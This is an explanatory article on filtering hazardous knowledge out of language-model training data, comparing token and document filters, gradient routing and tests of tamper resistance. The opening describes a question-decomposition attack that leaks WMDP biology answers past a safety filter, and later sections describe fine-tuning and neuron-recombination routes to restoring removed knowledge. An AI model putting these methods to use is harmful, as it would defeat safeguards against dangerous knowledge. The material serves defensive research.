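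They tested this with a small model that broke forbidden questions into innocent-looking ones, put those to a larger model behind a safety filter, and combined the replies. On biology questions from WMDP, the method leaked about twice as much information, by their measure, as a well-known jailbreak that got the larger model to answer directly, and it triggered the filter less often. The larger model could leak only information it had learned in training, so the experiment does not show that the attack would work on a model that had never learned the individual facts.

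As a defence, they propose limiting the expected leakage about a forbidden answer to ε over k questions, even for the best-placed attacker. One way to do this is to reply to each question with probability

t = ε₁ / (the most that any single answer could leak),

and otherwise return a blank, where ε₁ is the leakage allowed per question and t can't exceed 1. If the developer allows a total leakage of 1 over 100 questions, ε₁ is 0.01. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.5, the model may reply only 2% of the time, and honest users get only 2% of its normal usefulness. (If the answers depend on one another, the total limit has an extra term.) Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any mechanism with such a guarantee restricts what honest users can learn when their questions are close to the forbidden ones.

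Their guarantee needs a list of forbidden questions and answers, a limit on the number of questions, and a description of what attackers might already believe. The last requirement brings back the guess about auxiliary information that differential privacy had made unnecessary. Recognising a forbidden answer is also difficult. *LLM Censorship* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, argues that screening answers by meaning is impossible in general, because a model can follow a user's instructions about how to express them. It also shows that the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no program could give the right verdict in every case.

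The developer of an open-weight model can't even enforce the limit on questions, because anyone with a copy can ask as many as they like. They can also delete the code that returns the blanks.

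## Which properties make a filter harder to defeat?

No developer can prove that removed knowledge will stay out of an open-weight model, so a good filter makes the knowledge hard to put back. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, all on fairly small models and mostly on harmless topics. The argument for some other precautions, mainly in how developers test a filter, comes from the failures of anonymised data.

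### Removing passages instead of documents

Suppose a 5,000-word hiking guide contains one paragraph on altitude sickness. A filter that classifies whole documents must either keep the paragraph or delete the guide. The filter that Rathi and Radford describe in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* can remove the paragraph and keep the rest.

Rathi and Radford chose to remove medicine and keep biology, the most closely related subject. To label individual tokens, they started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal calculations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, and the researchers kept 600 of these. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated one.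 The second rule lets the filter remove the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter".

Labelling an entire corpus this way would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. The classifier reads text in both directions because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" means a germ or a computer program.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. In *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens, but training never adjusts its parameters to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the words, but this leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

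The tested filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The 7,000-fold loss of training efficiency mentioned earlier came from removing tokens in the largest models, compared with a 30-fold loss from document filtering. When a Claude model judged answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one.

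Rathi and Radford found that filtering out individual tokens made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions, despite the worry that a filtered model could not recognise dangerous requests. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

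To see how long the effects last, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. Models filtered by removal needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as models treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal calculations on a subject towards random values. Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi ran a similar comparison in *DETER*. The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to overcome each safeguard, as a multiple of the amount for document filtering.

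| Safeguard | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | *DETER*, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 2 | not tested |
| Token filtering, removal | 8.7 | 2.2 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, which probably explains part of the difference in the first row. The difference in the last row matters more. Model size may explain some of it, because the advantage of removing tokens in *DETER* grew from 1.3 at 113 million parameters to 2.2 at 1 billion, although the largest model also had a stricter token filter. Both teams found that the effect of removing tokens lasts longer than that of deleting documents, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

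Glarou and Jaggi's results also raise some doubt about whether token filtering is more selective. At 1 billion parameters, each of their filters removed 20% of the text. The token filter increased the model's error on medical questions 2.4 times as much as the document filter did, but it also increased the error on biology questions 2.3 times as much. Rathi and Radford's evidence is better on this point because they compared many settings of each filter. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medical questions would probably have increased the error on biology questions more.

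### How many missed documents are too many?

If 10,000 documents in a corpus teach an unwanted subject, a filter with 99% recall leaves 100 of them. How much a model can learn from those 100 depends on how much the original documents overlapped. If each of the 10,000 reported a different finding, the filter removes 99% of the findings.

But suppose the documents repeat only 50 facts, with 200 documents for each. A filter with 99% recall would miss an average of two documents per fact. The chance that it catches all 200 documents for a particular fact is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so about 43 of the 50 facts would remain in the corpus. To have a 90% chance of removing a particular fact completely, the filter would need a recall of about 99.95%. These figures assume that the misses are independent. In practice, the documents a filter misses tend to resemble each other, such as those in one language,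 so some facts might survive in many copies and others in none.

Higher recall usually means deleting more harmless text. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the 10,000 unwanted documents with 80% precision, so it also deletes 2,375 harmless ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to reach 99% recall and precision drops to 40%, the filter catches 400 more unwanted documents but deletes 12,475 more harmless ones.

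Rathi and Radford measured the effect of classification errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random and training models on the results. If the classifier is right with probability a and they flip a share r of its labels, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The best classifier was 89% accurate, measured against the labels from the sparse autoencoder. Randomly flipping 10% of its labels therefore raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further increases made less difference once it was high. Because random flips spread the mistakes evenly, the experiment can't show what happens if a filter misses one branch of medicine entirely.

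A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes far more text than it should. If the target is medical text, such a filter deletes nearly all of it but only part of everything else, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford tested this in models of up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, stricter filters gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, but they also made the models worse at everything.

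They also tested whether a classifier could learn from the labels of a weaker one, which matters because expert labels are expensive. The token classifier became more accurate than the one that had supplied its labels, but the document classifier became less accurate.

For specialist knowledge, catching every hazardous document may not be worth deleting more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained one further model, using the classifier throughout training to check every document the word list flagged and put back those it classified as harmless. Compared with deleting all the flagged documents, this raised the average score on their two stricter biology tests only from 29.9% to 30.5%, and the average on general tests from 55.5% to 57.4%. They trained only one model of each kind, so differences this small could be due to chance.

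### Text about a subject and text that teaches it

A filter that searches for French as a topic might delete a newspaper article on the politics of the French language, even though the article teaches hardly any French. It might also keep a restaurant menu with translations, which is about food but teaches some French.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter's classifier looks for tokens related to medical knowledge, although they want to remove the tokens that improve a model's medical ability. They suggest that developers could instead measure how much each piece of text contributes to that ability and filter by the result.

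An *influence function* estimates how a model's output would change if a certain passage were added to its training text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the idea to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The usual formula is

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L.

Here f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a correct French translation, and L is the model's error on the passage. ∇f and ∇L list how much f and L change with each parameter. H records how the effect of changing one parameter on the total training error depends on all the others. A passage has high influence if learning to predict it also makes the translation more probable. For 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it.

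A filter based on influence could catch both the menu and text with no obvious connection to the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has approved.

But influence scores describe a model that has already learned the subject, so the developer must first train one on unfiltered text. They can also understate the effect of repetition. If 200 pages teach the same fact, adding or removing any one of them hardly matters, so each page may get a low score even though together they teach the fact thoroughly.

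The wording of the test question also affects a passage's score. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage's influence falls almost to zero when its key phrases appear in the opposite order from those in the question. A page containing "the capital of Peru is Lima" might score highly for a question in the same order and close to zero for one that starts with Lima. A developer would have to ask about each fact in several ways.

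Two studies have tried filtering by influence, both on fine-tuning data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied models that misbehave after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers removed the most or least influential examples, retrained the model 12 times for each filter, and compared the results with those of a standard classifier of harmful content. Influence scores calculated from half the test questions worked as well as scores from all of them, so a developer might not need to list every dangerous question in advance. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that simpler ways of scoring examples gave similar results with about a tenth of the computation.

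These studies tried to change how a model behaves, not to keep it ignorant of a subject. No published study appears to have filtered a pretraining corpus by influence and then tested whether the removed knowledge stayed out, though the argument for such filtering is sound.

### Confining what the filter misses

Each batch of training text can normally change every parameter in a model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which parameters a particular text can change. A developer can use it to collect knowledge of one subject in one part of the model, then delete that part after training. Cloud and colleagues found that the knowledge still collected in the chosen part when they applied the method to only some of the relevant text.

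Igor Shilov and colleagues developed a version of this method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserved a small share of each layer's parameters for the unwanted subject and divided the training text into three groups.

1. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved parameters.
2. Text confidently labelled as harmless trains the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
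3. All other text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

When training was over, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The third group contains the unwanted text that the classifier missed. Much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved parameters, because the model already uses them for the subject. Shilov's team measured how strongly different texts changed each part of the model and found that unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mainly changed the reserved parameters.

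In their first experiment, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They measured how much of the missed Spanish reached the rest of the model:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training).

For one model with 64 million parameters, 20% of the Spanish training text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million). Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. With an ordinary filter, leakage is always 1, because the model learns from missed text as it would from any other.

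English and Spanish are unusually easy to separate, and a dangerous subject would overlap far more with related harmless ones. In a more realistic second experiment, Shilov's team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. The method removed more of this knowledge than filters did for the same performance on other subjects, but it needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach that performance.

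The method hardly increased resistance to fine-tuning. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the lost ability, compared with 85 million for a model trained without the articles labelled as biology and only 13 million for RMU. The method does limit the harm from text the filter misses, and this advantage may become more important as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research showing that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays about the same as the model gets larger. If accidental misses work the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters.

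Roland and colleagues also tested their removable neurons in the harder setting mentioned earlier, where half the training data was unlabelled. Deleting the neurons lowered the compute ratio on the removed subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary filter. This is a clear improvement, but a ratio of 0.60 means the models still learned a good deal, even if some of it is only general language.

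These results all come from experiments on language models. Anonymisation has no equivalent, because no part of a published table absorbs the details its publisher overlooked.

### Removing the groundwork

The anonymisation record suggests another precaution, which is to remove some of the harmless material from which someone could work out what was deleted. Suppose a developer wants a model that can't work out how to bake bread. Deleting 500 bread recipes leaves perhaps 20,000 pages on yeast, flour and ovens. Deleting those too would make the model less useful to brewers, cheesemakers and biology students. The model would stay more useful if the developer found a step in the reasoning that few other people need, such as the proportion of flour to water, and removed only the pages that give it.

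Two teams have compared narrow and wide filters. In the Wikipedia experiment, a wider filter removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology. It suppressed knowledge of biology more strongly than the narrower filter, but an attacker could restore that knowledge with 92 million tokens of fine-tuning text, only about 8% more than the narrower filter required and the same amount as for the removable parameters. The model also lost so much knowledge of the three extra subjects that the narrower filter gave a better balance between suppressing biology and preserving related subjects.

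Widening the filter did less harm in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Aaron Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 650 million parameters, using a series of filters in which each wider filter removed everything the narrower ones did. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest. It raised the models' error on viral proteins about 1.6 times as much as the narrowest did, and hardly changed their error on other proteins.

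Wide filters did little harm there because the models learned little about other proteins from viral ones. School chemistry, by contrast, is useful in many other subjects, so a filter that removed it would harm far more users. Roland and colleagues warn that if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, but that it can also lower the quality of the training data.

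These experiments measured how well models predict text or protein sequences, not whether a wider filter stops a model from deducing what the developer removed. The wider filters may have helped only by catching material that the narrower ones missed, since articles on medicine, for example, often contain some biology. Removing the information a model would need to make a deduction makes logical sense, and unlearning researchers have adopted it as a goal, but for pretraining filters the evidence still comes mainly from past releases of anonymised data.

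### Testing against an informed attacker

Netflix badly underestimated what outsiders could do with a few approximate ratings, so a developer testing a filter should assume that the attacker has good outside material. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support this assumption, since fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract defeated every defence they tried.

A test should also let the attacker choose the best method. Glarou and Jaggi tried several training settings against each model and counted only the one that restored its medical ability fastest. O'Brien and colleagues note that even a careful test shows only the least an attacker could achieve, because someone else may find a better attack. Maiwald and colleagues tested one kind of fine-tuning and expect that attacks needing fewer resources may exist. A claim that a model "resists tampering" should therefore state which attacks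 were tried and with what resources.

The most resistant method in *DETER* shows why a budget should be stated as an absolute amount. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. This produced the 20-fold gain over filtering mentioned earlier. Filtering alone had lasted for only about 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. The gain raised that to 2.1 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the text the model had been trained on.

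O'Brien and colleagues' models remained below the unfiltered level after 305 million tokens. This need not contradict Glarou and Jaggi's result, because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted an attack as successful when the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that had learned from educational web pages. Some of that recovery may have come from learning how papers are written. When the attack ended, the models with the extra suppression were still worse on medical questions than the filtered ones. A test should therefore state what counts as success, as well as how much text and computing power the attacker had.

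Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing power for one of O'Brien's long fine-tuning runs would cost about $50, if the attacker already had suitable data.

A developer also needs test material that the filter did not select. In *DETER*, the same classifier chose the documents to remove and sorted some of the test text. If it failed to recognise dentistry as medicine, dentistry would stay in the training data but be missing from the medical test, so the filter would look more effective than it was. Glarou and Jaggi reduced this problem by also testing on medical papers and exam questions from other sources.

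Attackers may know exactly how a filter works. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, their prompts and a sample of 100 terms from the word list, but not the documents they had removed. Someone who knows the rules can look for accounts that would have passed, such as those in plain language or in French. They can also use a similar filter to search a public corpus for the kind of documents it rejects. Cohen's attack on anonymised tables likewise relied on knowing the anonymiser's rule.

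A developer should ask how well the filter would work if everyone could read its word list. Keeping the list secret may slow attackers down, but people can guess many of the terms from the subject, and the developer can't change a published model if the list leaks. No published study appears to have measured how much attackers gain from knowing a filter's details, so this advice is based on experience with anonymised data releases.

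Developers should also judge their releases together, because two separately anonymised tables can expose someone when combined, even if each protects that person on its own. Similarly, if one model knew nothing about yeast and another knew nothing about ovens, someone with access to both could still learn how to make bread.

Models with removable parts carry a more direct risk. Suppose a developer uses Roland and colleagues' method to publish one version that keeps winemaking and another that keeps cheesemaking. The two versions have the same core, so anyone could copy the winemaking neurons into the cheesemaking version to combine both subjects in one model. Roland and colleagues found that several groups of neurons work well together even though the model was never trained with all of them switched on.

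O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models with an unfiltered one of the same design so that researchers could compare them. Anyone who wants the biology that the filter removed can download the unfiltered model. That does little harm here because all the models are weaker than others that are freely available, but a developer that did the same with its most capable model would make its filter pointless.
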